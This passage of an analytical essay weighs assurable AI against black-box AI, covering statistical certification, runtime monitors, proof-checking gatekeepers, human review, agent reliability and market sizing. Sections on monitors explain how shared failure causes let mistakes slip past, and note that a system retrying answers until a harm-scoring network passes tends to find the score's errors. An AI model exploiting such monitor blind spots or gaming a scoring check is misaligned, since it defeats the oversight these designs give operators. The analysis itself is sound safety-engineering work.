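pictures. If δ is one in a billion per picture, n is about 2.3 billion billion, which would take some 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. If δ is 1%, about 23,000 pictures are enough. Other formulas need far fewer pictures for very small δ, but still billions. Statistical certification is therefore practical for uses that tolerate errors of around a per cent, and regulators already admit many black boxes to those.

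The guarantee has other gaps. The test starts from pictures the network gets right, so it doesn't count pedestrians the network misses in perfect conditions. The one-in-a-billion point on a bell curve is six standard deviations from the average, where even thousands of samples provide little evidence of whether the curve still fits. When researchers added random typing errors to text for a language model, the results often didn't follow a bell curve. The estimates were still close to the truth, but the formal guarantee no longer applied.

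Statistical certification doesn't reduce the network's performance, but the certificate gives no assurance outside the agreed range of disturbances. Levy and Perl think such certificates could serve as evidence under the EU's AI Act, but they find that no major jurisdiction has yet set a value of δ for AI. Medicine uses a simpler version of the idea. For example, the IDx-DR eye-screening trial had numerical targets for accuracy.

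### A monitor and a backup

In runtime assurance, a monitor watches the black box and hands over to a simple, verified backup before the situation becomes unsafe. Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 metres per second, and the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The car needs 20²/(2 × 5), or 40 metres, to stop. If the handover takes half a second, the car travels another 10 metres before braking. The monitor lets the network drive as long as the road is clear for more than 50 metres, and otherwise the backup brakes. The car won't hit a stationary obstacle ahead, however bad the network's decisions are.

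This guarantee assumes that the sensors detect the obstacle and that the brakes work as expected. On ice, the car might slow by only 1 metre per second every second and need 200 metres to stop. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls for monitors that check whether such assumptions still hold. It also notes that the backup has to suit the system, since switching off the controller of a moving car isn't safe.

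Some regulators already accept arrangements of this kind, such as the automatic order checks at American brokers and the safe stop that Arizona requires of driverless cars. Approval is harder to get in aviation because EASA does not yet accept trained networks in the most critical components. A developer could argue that a network with a verified monitor and backup is no longer critical because its failure wouldn't endanger the aircraft. That argument depends on how often the monitor fails at the same time as the network.

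### How much does a monitor help?

Suppose the black box makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, the monitor misses one such mistake in 1,000, and the backup always works. If the misses are independent of the causes of the mistakes, the whole system fails once in 10 million hours, which is aviation's limit for level B.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that failure rates multiply in this way only if the failures are independent. Often they aren't. Fog can hide an obstacle from the network's camera and from the monitor's, and the same wrong map can mislead both. Let c be the share of dangerous mistakes whose cause also blinds the monitor. With p for the black box's rate of mistakes and m for the monitor's miss rate in all other cases, the system's failure rate is

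p × [c + (1 − c)m]

| Mistakes with a shared cause (c) | System fails once in | Improvement over the black box alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,000,000 hours | 1,000 times |
| 0.1% | 5,000,000 hours | 500 times |
| 1% | 910,000 hours | 91 times |
| 5% | 196,000 hours | 20 times |
| 20% | 50,000 hours | 5 times |

If 5% of the system's mistakes have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, making the monitor better at catching the rest hardly helps. Even if it caught all the rest, there would still be a failure every 200,000 hours. It would be better to give the monitor a different kind of sensor, such as radar.

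Testing can't easily show that c is small. If the monitor caught 3,000 mistakes in a row, engineers could be 95% confident that it misses no more than one in 1,000. They can stage 3,000 mistakes in a simulator, but they may not think of the causes that matter. Waiting for 3,000 real mistakes would take 30 million hours, as long as testing the whole system directly. The case for independence must therefore come from analyzing how the monitor works, which is possible only if the monitor is assurable.

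Handing over control is also risky. If the monitor raises a false alarm every 100 hours, and one takeover in 10,000 causes an accident because the car stops in a fast lane, false alarms cause an accident every million hours. That is ten times the accident rate from missed mistakes in the first row of the table. A more sensitive monitor misses fewer mistakes but raises more false alarms, so beyond some point extra sensitivity makes the system less safe. Takeovers also reduce performance, since a car that spends 2% of its time at half speed covers 1% less distance.

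### Outputs that need a proof

Unlike a monitor, which watches what happens, a gatekeeper checks each output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a design in which the verifier looks for a proof that the output meets the safety specification, given a mathematical model of the system's surroundings (the world model).

For example, a neural network might propose how much each power station should generate over the next hour. The world model gives the current in every power line for any demand within a forecast range, and the specification sets a maximum current for each line. The verifier has to prove that no demand in the range would overload a line. If it can't, the operator uses a cautious standard plan.

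A proof that is very hard to find can still be easy to check. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, so people don't need to understand the proof or the network that produced the output. They rank verifiers from level 0, with no numerical guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary tests reach level 1 or 2, and strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much it has left unchecked.

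The guarantee holds only insofar as the world model is right. According to a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at one in 10,000 and a decision every minute, the guaranteed probability is 87% for a day. To guarantee 99.9% for a year, q would have to be below about one in 500 million. The true probability may be much higher, since an error in the model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof doesn't establish how much higher.

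Engineers can make the model more cautious. If they assume demand will be between 20 and 40 gigawatts instead of 28 and 32, the proof covers more of what might happen. But the verifier will reject more plans that would have worked, and the operator will use the expensive standard plan more often. This is the main loss of performance, and it is largest in fields that scientists understand poorly.

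Some of the other costs fall over time. Developers have to repeat tests for every new model, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that they can reuse specifications and verification tools, once these exist, for later models at little extra cost. If so, a gatekeeper suits developers who replace their black boxes every few months.

Regulators have less experience with gatekeepers than with monitors. Aviation authorities do let proofs replace some tests of conventional software. ARIA once hoped for international agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers, but now thinks this is less likely to come in time. Ammann, who runs its programme, writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". A regulator also needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the version of the system in use.

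### A person signs off

Regulators probably accept human approval more readily than any of the technical options. Human approval is already part of reading medical scans, European credit decisions and EASA's approach to AI tools whose output a person fully checks.

Approval makes someone responsible, but it doesn't put a limit on the failure rate. It assumes the reviewer has the time, information and independence to disagree. Levy and Perl cite research showing that people who oversee large numbers of automated decisions are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too easily.

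The bias can cancel out improvements in the AI, because a reviewer is in effect a monitor whose miss rate depends on how good the black box seems. Suppose a system gets 2% of cases wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, so 0.8% of cases end badly. A new version gets only 1% wrong, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches just 20% of the errors, so 0.8% of cases still end badly.

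Approval also limits how much time the AI can save. If a job takes ten minutes and checking the AI's work takes six, the saving can't exceed 40%, however good the AI becomes. Software is an extreme case. Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more code in an hour than teams of people used to write in months, and nobody can read that much code carefully. But AI systems can increasingly supply proofs along with the code.

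### AI systems that write proofs

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that a computer could check. The best single model succeeded in 67.5% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, but 17.9% in Lean, where the proof's author has to supply more of the steps. The better-known figures of 82% and 27% count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

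Results in Lean have improved quickly since that test, in which GPT-5 solved 14.3% of the tasks from VERINA, a set of 189 short programming problems. By March 2026, *WybeCoder* (2026) reported 64.6% with the same model, although it used many more attempts and a different style of program. In October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) described a system built on Anthropic's Fable 5 that settled all 189 tasks, either by proving the required statement or by proving it false. The system also settled 597 of 600 statements from a test based on industrial verification projects.

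Since these tests had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues made a harder one from programs in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. The proofs had to account for details that textbook versions leave out, such as numbers too large for the computer's memory format. Given half an hour per statement, the system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. It proved 84.1% of statements about unusual inputs, but 31.0% of explicit contracts, which specify what a program requires and what it guarantees in return. Some of the statements it failed to prove may have been false.

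If AI systems had done nine-tenths of the proof work on the seL4 operating-system kernel, the whole project would have taken about 4 person-years instead of about 22. Savings on that scale would make verified monitors, backups and gatekeepers much cheaper, but they would also make purely assurable software cheaper, so they don't clearly favour either approach. A language model can write a program and a proof without being part of the delivered product, so the customer runs only software that engineers can check.

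Writing a correct specification is becoming harder than producing a program verified against it. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examines CLEVER, a set of 161 tasks in which a system must turn an English description into a specification and a verified program. When CLEVER came out, the best systems completed one task. Sosso and colleagues completed up to 96.2% of the tasks whose official specifications and other fixed parts were sound, but they found that 80 of the 161 official specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

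AI systems also struggle to write specifications for newer problems. In *VeriContest* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of programming competition problems but an acceptable specification for only 57.2%, and it got the specification, code and proof all right for 6.8%. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of their successful results and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated, so a program with a valid proof can still do the wrong thing.

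### When nobody can write the specification

These were short programs with a definite purpose, which most work in natural language lacks. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would take a very detailed model of the world, because the harm depends on who follows the advice and what happens next. A developer could instead try to prove that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs out of a black box.

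A developer could also use a second neural network to score advice for harm and prove that no answer scores above a limit. The proof would be only as reliable as the second network's scores. A system that keeps trying answers until one passes will tend to find the cases where the score is wrong, so this check may get weaker as the system gets more capable.

Sometimes a specification for the whole system is enough. Engineers can define how far a car must stay from anything solid, even though nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like in a photograph. That works as long as the car has a trustworthy way to locate solid objects. Nothing similar is available for open-ended medical advice, where the benefit or harm comes from the words themselves.

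Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such doubts that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a world model that people can inspect, but it doesn't help a developer who has no adequate model and wants a certificate now.

### Is a hybrid assurable AI or black-box AI?

A system that puts a neural network behind a verified gatekeeper is both black-box and assurable, since the network stays opaque but engineers can prove the safety property that matters for the whole system. Whether the assurance penalty is positive or negative can depend on how one classifies this hybrid.

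In the invented example with two markets, the black-box system had a deployable value of 95 and the assurable one 120. Suppose a developer adds a guard to the black box. The guard blocks some good outputs, which lowers the score from 90 to 85, and the total extra cost rises from 4 to 20. But regulators now admit the system to all of both markets, so the guarded system has a deployable value of 85 + 85 − 20 = 150.

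| How the hybrid counts | Best assurable system | Best black-box system | Assurance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left out | 120 | 95 | −26% |
| As assurable AI | 150 | 95 | −58% |
| As black-box AI | 120 | 150 | +20% |

How to treat the hybrid depends on the decision someone has to make. A company deciding whether to pay for assurance should compare the hybrid with the same network without a guard, so the relevant figure is the negative penalty of 58%. A government deciding whether to steer research away from neural networks should count the hybrid as black-box AI, because its developer didn't replace the network. The hybrid considerably weakens the argument for a change of paradigm, which is about the second decision.

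The +20% figure assumes that regulators trust the guard. The hybrid would still beat the assurable system if the guard cut its score to 71, but it would lose if regulators admitted it to less than about 65% of the regulated market. Their most likely reasons for restricting it are shared causes of failure and doubtful world models.

Assurable systems have trouble with many of the same tasks as hybrids. To certify an assurable system, engineers have to specify what it must do, and they can often use the same specification to check a black box's output. If they can't write one, as with open-ended diagnosis, they can't prove that either kind of system is correct. Assurable systems have a clearer advantage when the requirement is about how a decision was made. For example, a lender can use a gatekeeper to stop its model from granting loans above a set limit, but not to explain to an applicant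 why the model rejected them.

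## How should the markets that assurable systems would open be counted?

The count should include only work that assurable AI can do and black-box AI can't because it lacks assurance. Official statistics report the output of whole sectors without separating out this work, so it is easy to count far too much.

American health care shows how large the error can be. The government's accounts put health spending at about $4.87 trillion in 2023, but most of that pays for nursing, buildings, drugs, equipment and administration. AI that diagnosed and treated patients would mainly do doctors' work. In *Who Values Human Capitalists' Human Capital?* (2023), the economists Joshua Gottlieb, Maria Polyakova and colleagues matched the register of American doctors to tax records and found that doctors' earnings made up 8.6% of health spending. That share of 2023 spending is about $420 billion.

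Nobody has official figures for the remaining steps, so the shares marked as guesses in the table only illustrate the method.

| What is counted | Share of the row above | Billions of dollars a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All health spending | | 4,870 |
| Doctors' earnings | 8.6% | 420 |
| Work AI could do | 50% (guess) | 210 |
| Work closed to black boxes | 60% (guess) | 126 |
| Work closed for want of assurance alone | 50% (guess) | 63 |
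| Work an assurable system could do | 10% (guess) | 6 |

The first guess leaves out surgery, physical examinations and other hands-on work. The second allows for the scans that black boxes may already read. The third removes work that would stay closed even to fully assured software, for example because insurers won't pay for it or nobody has shown that it helps patients. The last is low because assurable systems can handle dosing rules and narrow predictions but not an open-ended consultation.

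The result is about 0.13% of health spending. Each guess could be wrong by a factor of two or more, and earnings understate the value of treating people who now go without a doctor. But even if assurable systems could do everything in the second-to-last row, they would gain $63 billion of work, or 1.3% of the sector, so counting all of health care would overstate their gain by a factor of 77.

### The break-even point

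The same reasoning gives a general test. Set the value that black-box AI could yield with no restrictions at 1. Let w be the share of that value in regulated markets, and let p be the admission share. Black boxes earn all of the open market and a fraction p of the regulated one:

V(black box) = (1 − w) + wp = 1 − w(1 − p)

Let r be the assurable system's performance relative to the black box, and assume for now that it is the same in every market. The assurable system may serve all of both markets, so it earns r(1 − w) + rw, which is simply r. Leaving costs aside, the penalty is therefore

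1 − r / [1 − w(1 − p)]

and it is negative only if

r > 1 − w(1 − p)

If 30% of AI's potential value is in regulated markets and black boxes are allowed in half of those markets, black boxes lose 15% of their potential value. An assurable system must then perform at least 85% as well as a black box to be worth as much. The table gives this threshold under other assumptions.

| Regulated share of value (w) | Black boxes shut out (p = 0) | Half admitted (p = 0.5) | Mostly admitted (p = 0.9) |
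| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Even if regulators exclude black boxes completely, that can't make up for a performance gap larger than w, the regulated markets' share of AI's value. If that share is 10%, the penalty can be negative only if assurable systems perform more than 90% as well as black boxes. Costs raise the required performance. In the invented example with two equal markets and an admission share of a tenth, the assurable system needed a relative performance of 0.55 before costs and 0.66 after them.

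A single value of r is also generous to assurable systems, because they are weakest at language and vision, which much of the closed work depends on. Let r₁ be their relative performance in the open market and r₂ in the regulated one. The condition for a negative penalty becomes

w(r₂ − p) > (1 − w)(1 − r₁)

The left side is what assurable systems gain in the regulated market, and the right side is what they lose in the open one. With w at 0.3, p at 0.5 and r₂ at 0.9, the gain is 0.12, so the assurable system can perform about 17% worse than black boxes in the open market before the loss outweighs the gain. If r₂ falls to 0.5, the gain disappears, because doing all the regulated work half as well as black boxes is worth no more than the half that black boxes are allowed to do.

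### Using both kinds of system

The break-even test compares an economy that uses only assurable AI with one that uses only black boxes. Most buyers can use both. In such a mixed portfolio, black boxes serve the open market and whichever kind yields more serves the regulated one. Before costs, the portfolio is worth

(1 − w) + w × max(p, r)

With w at 0.3, p at 0.5 and r at 0.9, the three strategies compare as follows.

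| Strategy | Value | Penalty for using only assurable AI instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only black boxes | 0.85 | −6% |
| Only assurable AI | 0.90 | 0% |
| Mixed portfolio | 0.97 | +7% |

The penalty is negative against one baseline and positive against the other, even though the systems are the same. If black boxes keep the half of the regulated market that admits them and assurable systems serve only the rest, the portfolio's value rises to 0.985 and the penalty to almost 9%. Before costs, assurable AI on its own can beat a mixed portfolio only if it outperforms black boxes in the open market, because the portfolio already uses assurable AI wherever it earns more.

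People still have a reason to develop assurable AI as part of a mixed portfolio. Adding it to an economy of black boxes raises value from 0.85 to 0.97, or by 14%. These figures support paying up to 0.12 to add assurable systems, but not giving up black boxes.

A company can also combine assurable and black-box AI in a single product. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and the company uses a method that costs 100 times as much for that action alone, its total costs rise by only about 10%. But someone has to recognise the dangerous actions in advance, which may be harder than handling them.

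### When a mixed portfolio loses

Running two technologies costs more than running one. In this example the mixed portfolio is ahead of the purely assurable one by 0.07, so it falls behind if keeping the black boxes adds more than 0.07 in costs. A large bank can spread the cost of two engineering teams over millions of customers, but a small clinic may prefer one supplier.

A ban on black boxes would also remove the mixed portfolio's advantage by leaving only the assurable part, but value would fall from 0.97 to 0.90. The assurable system would look better only because nobody could use the alternative. The ban would be worthwhile if black boxes did more than 0.07 of damage to outsiders, but that benefit would come from safety rather than from opened markets.

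An accident involving a black box in the open market could make patients and regulators refuse all AI, which would also reduce the value of the assurable part of the portfolio. An economy that used only assurable systems might avoid this. It would be worth more than the mixed portfolio if the expected loss were above about 7% of the portfolio's value, as it would be with a 15% chance each year of a scandal that destroyed half that value. The closest real case suggests a weaker effect, since Waymo kept expanding with similar technology after the Cruise accident.

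### How reliable does a system have to be?

Performance is more than a single number, because some failures cost far more than others. Suppose a success earns 1 and an unnoticed failure costs c. A system that succeeds with probability s is worth running only if s − (1 − s)c is positive, or

s > c/(1 + c)

If a failure costs as much as a success earns, a system is worth running when it is right more than half the time. If a failure costs four times as much, the system has to be right more than 80% of the time, and if it costs 99 times as much, more than 99%.

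The average cost of a failure is hard to measure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. If 99 failures in 100 cost 1 and the other costs 10,000, the average is about 101. A tester who observed 50 failures would have a 60% chance of seeing none of the expensive ones and so estimating the average at 1.

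METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results from a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives the best-known measure of how success depends on the length of a task. METR times human experts on each task in a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve showing how an AI agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the agent has a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent works.

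Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. An agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Every doubling of a task's length then squares the chance of success. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate s is

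T = T₅₀ × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

The horizon for 80% success is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the horizon for 99% success is about a seventieth of it. An agent that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks could therefore do only tasks of about 10 minutes with 99% reliability. If this held in general, such an agent would be suitable for little more than short tasks wherever mistakes had serious consequences.

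### Checking the ten-minute figure

Real measurements don't fit the constant-rate model well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first measured that model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. Ord's formula predicts about 93 minutes at 80%, more than three times the measured figure. Part of the gap may be noise. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and at the lower end the formula would predict 35 minutes, not far from the measured 27. METR (2026) later narrowed the uncertainty for recent models by enlarging the test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubling the number that take people at least eight hours.

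Ord has since changed his mind. In a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution. This curve has an extra number, k, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is lower if the rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton estimated k to be around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a k below 1, an agent does better on very long tasks than Ord first thought but worse on short ones, so its 99% horizon is probably shorter than the original formula predicts.

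How much shorter the 99% horizon is depends on the curve. Here are the 99% horizons for Opus 4.5 from Ord's original formula and from two other curves drawn through both of METR's figures.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| METR's usual curve (log-logistic) | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds |

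These tiny figures are extrapolations, too uncertain to base a business plan on. In Hamilton's own fits, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what the log-logistic curve predicts, and the data don't show which curve is better. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. If faulty marking programs rejected every answer on 2% of the tasks, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 99%.

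### Different tasks or bad luck?

The curves also give little evidence about how agents fail. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve like METR's can't establish that the failure rate falls during a task, because the same curve appears if each task has a constant failure rate that is higher for harder tasks. The long tasks that an agent completes would then mostly be the easy ones. The paper is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics.

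Repeated attempts at the same task provide more evidence about why agents fail. An agent that fails by bad luck may well succeed once and fail the next time, while one whose failures depend on the task will tend to succeed every time or never. Zhao found no evidence in METR's repeated runs that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For five leading models in the older data, the runs suggest that it rises, as it would if early mistakes led to later ones. That result depends on several assumptions that nobody can check with these data, and in the newer data it disappears if Zhao uses only tasks on which METR timed people.

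METR's data show that tasks differ a great deal. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Zhao also cites an analysis which found that, for an agent to succeed four times in a row half the time, tasks must be about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Under the constant-rate model, they would have to be four times shorter.

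A buyer who could identify the first third of those tasks in advance would have a very dependable system for them, despite its 50% average. Medical regulators try something similar when they approve a device for one intended use. It would therefore be wrong to divide the value of black-box AI by 70 because its 99% horizon is 70 times shorter. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's results and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An agent whose horizon shrinks from 30 minutes to 3 may therefore have lost only a little ability.

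### Are agents becoming more reliable?

The evidence on agents' reliability is less encouraging than their benchmark scores. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of 165 tasks required web searches and work with files, and another simulated an airline's customer service. The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made software tools fail at random and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

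Over those two years, accuracy rose quickly but overall reliability improved only slightly. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again under the same conditions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Many models handled tool failures well but did worse when someone rephrased the request.

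Recent models' stated confidence did match their accuracy more closely, so answers given with 80% confidence were right closer to 80% of the time. The models also broke fewer rules in the airline test, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But on the web and file tasks, their confidence became no better at separating successes from failures. This matters to a buyer who wants to accept only the answers an agent is sure of, because an agent's confidence can match its accuracy on average without being lower on the answers that are wrong.

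Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks and one way of running the agents on each, so their results may not hold for a product that a company has tuned for one job. They also distinguish between agents whose work a person can review before it is used and agents that act without review. A coding assistant that is right 90% of the time can be valuable because the programmer can check its work first, but a customer-service agent with the same success rate sends every mistake straight to the customer.

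Agents also do worse on real work than on tidy tests. Naam's November 2026 commentary, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, reaches the same success rate on tasks 4 hours long. The comparison is rough because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, who may take several times as long as staff who know it.

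*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest assessment, includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly at work a computer can check but were weaker at work that requires judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Assurable systems seem to share this weakness in judgement.

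### What unreliability does to the penalty

None of this research compares black boxes with assurable systems. The unreliability of black boxes reduces the penalty only if the assurable system is more reliable at the same job, or at least stops when it should.

A system that stops and hands some jobs to a person can be worth more than one that attempts every job, if failures are expensive enough. For example, a black box might complete 95% of jobs correctly and get 5% wrong without anyone noticing, while an assurable system completes 60%, gets 0.1% wrong and passes the rest to a person at no extra cost. If a success earns 1 and a failure costs 2, the black box is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 2, or 0.85 per job, and the assurable system about 0.60. If a failure costs 30, the black box loses 0.55 per job and the assurable system earns 0.57. The two are worth the same when a failure costs about seven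 times what a success earns.

Black boxes can be worth less than nothing in such jobs even if no regulator forbids them. This is the best economic argument for assurable AI because it doesn't depend on a rule that lawmakers might repeal. But it holds only if the assurable system exists and the black box has no affordable guard or human check. If a reviewer caught 90% of the black box's mistakes at a cost of 0.2 per job, the black box would be worth 0.95 − 0.2 − 0.005 × 30, or 0.60, slightly more than the assurable system.

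The calculation must also avoid counting unreliability twice. Regulators and buyers keep black-box systems out of some markets because those systems fail too often, so the admission share already reflects part of their unreliability. Applying a separate unreliability discount to the whole regulated market would count that part again.

Unreliability may also be temporary. Under the constant-rate model, agents' 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after their 50% horizon does. That takes about three and a half years if horizons double every seven months, as METR first measured, or about two years at the more recent pace of every four months. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, though the slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found is a reason to doubt this.

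### Money earned without certificates

Black-box AI already earns a great deal in markets that require no certificate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company expected its annualized revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of the year. Most of its customers used a model to chat or write software, and could ignore or correct a bad answer. This one company's expected revenue was more than three times the $6 billion of doctors' work that, by the guesses above, would be left for assurable systems.

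Revenue differs from deployable value, however, because it doesn't subtract costs. OpenAI was spending more than it earned in 2025, so its private value was negative that year. Revenue does show that many buyers will pay for AI that nobody can assure.

In surveys, firms that don't use AI seldom give certification as their main reason. The Office for National Statistics found that in 2023, 39% of British firms had difficulty identifying a use for AI, 21% mentioned cost and 16% a lack of skills. In an American census survey the following winter, most firms with no plans to use AI thought it didn't apply to their business. These answers are old for such a fast-moving technology, and a firm that sees no use for AI may not have reached the point where assurance would matter.

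People who do use AI complain more about mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world, in which the most common concern was unreliability, including the time people spend checking answers. That is a market for better assurance, but a developer might serve much of it with a more accurate black box or a quicker way to check the output.

### What insurers charge for not knowing

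Insurance is one of the few places where a lack of assurance could have a visible price. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

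Other insurers sell the cover. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. The exclusions therefore show that some insurers are unwilling to charge ordinary prices for a risk they would have to guess, not that black boxes are uninsurable.

A simple calculation suggests how much assurance could be worth to a policyholder. Suppose each failure causes a $1 million loss, and the insurer charges for the worst failure rate it can't rule out with 95% confidence. After n jobs without a failure, that rate is about 3/n.

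| Evidence about the system | Failure rate the insurer assumes | Premium per job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 jobs without a failure | 3 in 1,000 | $3,000 |
| 100,000 jobs without a failure | 3 in 100,000 | $30 |
| Trusted proof of at most one failure in a million | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 |

Assurance is worth most when a system is new. A proof then saves $2,999 per job, but only $29 once the black box has completed 100,000 jobs safely. The advantage lasts longer in fields where jobs are rare or conditions keep changing, because the safety record is then weaker evidence about the next job. Replacing the model can also make the record worthless.

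Real premiums include more than this. Insurers usually spread risk over many independent customers, and they worry that this would fail if a fault in one widely used model caused thousands of losses on the same day. An assurable system used by everyone would concentrate risk in the same way. A proof would reduce that risk only if it covered the fault.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting for approval costs sales when the technology changes quickly. The median wait for AI medical devices cleared in the United States in 2025 was 142 days. If a product would otherwise sell for three years before a better one replaces it, that wait costs about 13% of its sales. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, the newest models will handle tasks about twice as long when the product is cleared as they could when it was submitted.

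Assurable systems have to wait for approval too. They might get through faster if inspectors could check a proof instead of collecting new test results, but in aviation the rules for unfamiliar symbolic systems lag behind those for neural networks. Many assurable systems also have to be invented first, and black boxes can become easier to certify in the meantime. In the example with w at 0.3 and p at 0.5, an assurable system with a relative performance of 0.9 had a penalty of −6%. If regulators raise p to 0.8 before it arrives, the break-even point rises from 0.85 to 0.94 and the penalty becomes +4%. A verified guard around a black box could also raise p.

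Assurable AI can also avoid delays after the first approval. A company that has to apply again whenever it retrains a network may lose several months each time. If an assurable system's proof lets its developer change the software without applying again, the system's yearly value could rise even if its first approval took longer. The FDA's change control plans already give black boxes part of this advantage.

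### How much work can anyone verify?

Counting these markets requires an estimate of how much economically valuable work consists of tasks whose results people can formally verify. A sceptic asked for this figure in the comments on a reply by Ammann of ARIA to objections against guaranteed-safe AI. The sceptic doubted that anybody could write a specification that would stop an AI system from exploiting human psychology, and asked what fraction of the work would be covered if the answer was to use such systems only for verifiable tasks.

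Nobody appears to have published such an estimate. The closest is Dalrymple's figure of 16.9% for the value that safe systems might keep during a transition, but he assumed it for a model rather than deriving it from a count of tasks.

The count would depend on how much of a task has to be verified. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who favours formal guarantees, gave the example of a machine that makes DNA. A safety board would approve a list of sequences, and a gatekeeper would check that each order was on it. That check is easy to specify, but biologists' judgement about what belongs on the list is not, and he doesn't expect software to prove which sequences are harmless. A count of verifiable work could include all the work that uses the machine, or only checking orders against the list.

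Researchers could start with the American government's database of occupations, which breaks jobs down into thousands of tasks. Experts could judge whether anyone can specify a correct result for each task, or at least which results would be dangerous, and then weight the answers by wages. Until somebody does this, w(1 − p), the value that black boxes lose in regulated markets, is only an upper limit on what assurable AI could add there, because an assurable system may not exist for every excluded task.

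## What happened when people tried to fund and sell assurable AI?

In November 2025, ARIA, the British research agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI models for assured systems. It expected frontier models, the most capable general models, to acquire the same skills, and moved the money into tools for checking those models' output. Some companies similarly sell checks on black-box models instead of replacements for them. Customers pay for assurance, often because a rule or a powerful buyer requires it.

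### If proofs are worth so much, where are they?

Supporters of proof-based approaches to AI safety hoped for proofs about physical machines, such as a drone that provably can't hurt anyone or a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make a dangerous virus. In 2024 Andrew Dickson, a critic of these approaches, replied that such proofs would be worth a great deal of money even if AI posed no new danger. He argued that if they were remotely practical, several examples would already exist, and he knew of none.

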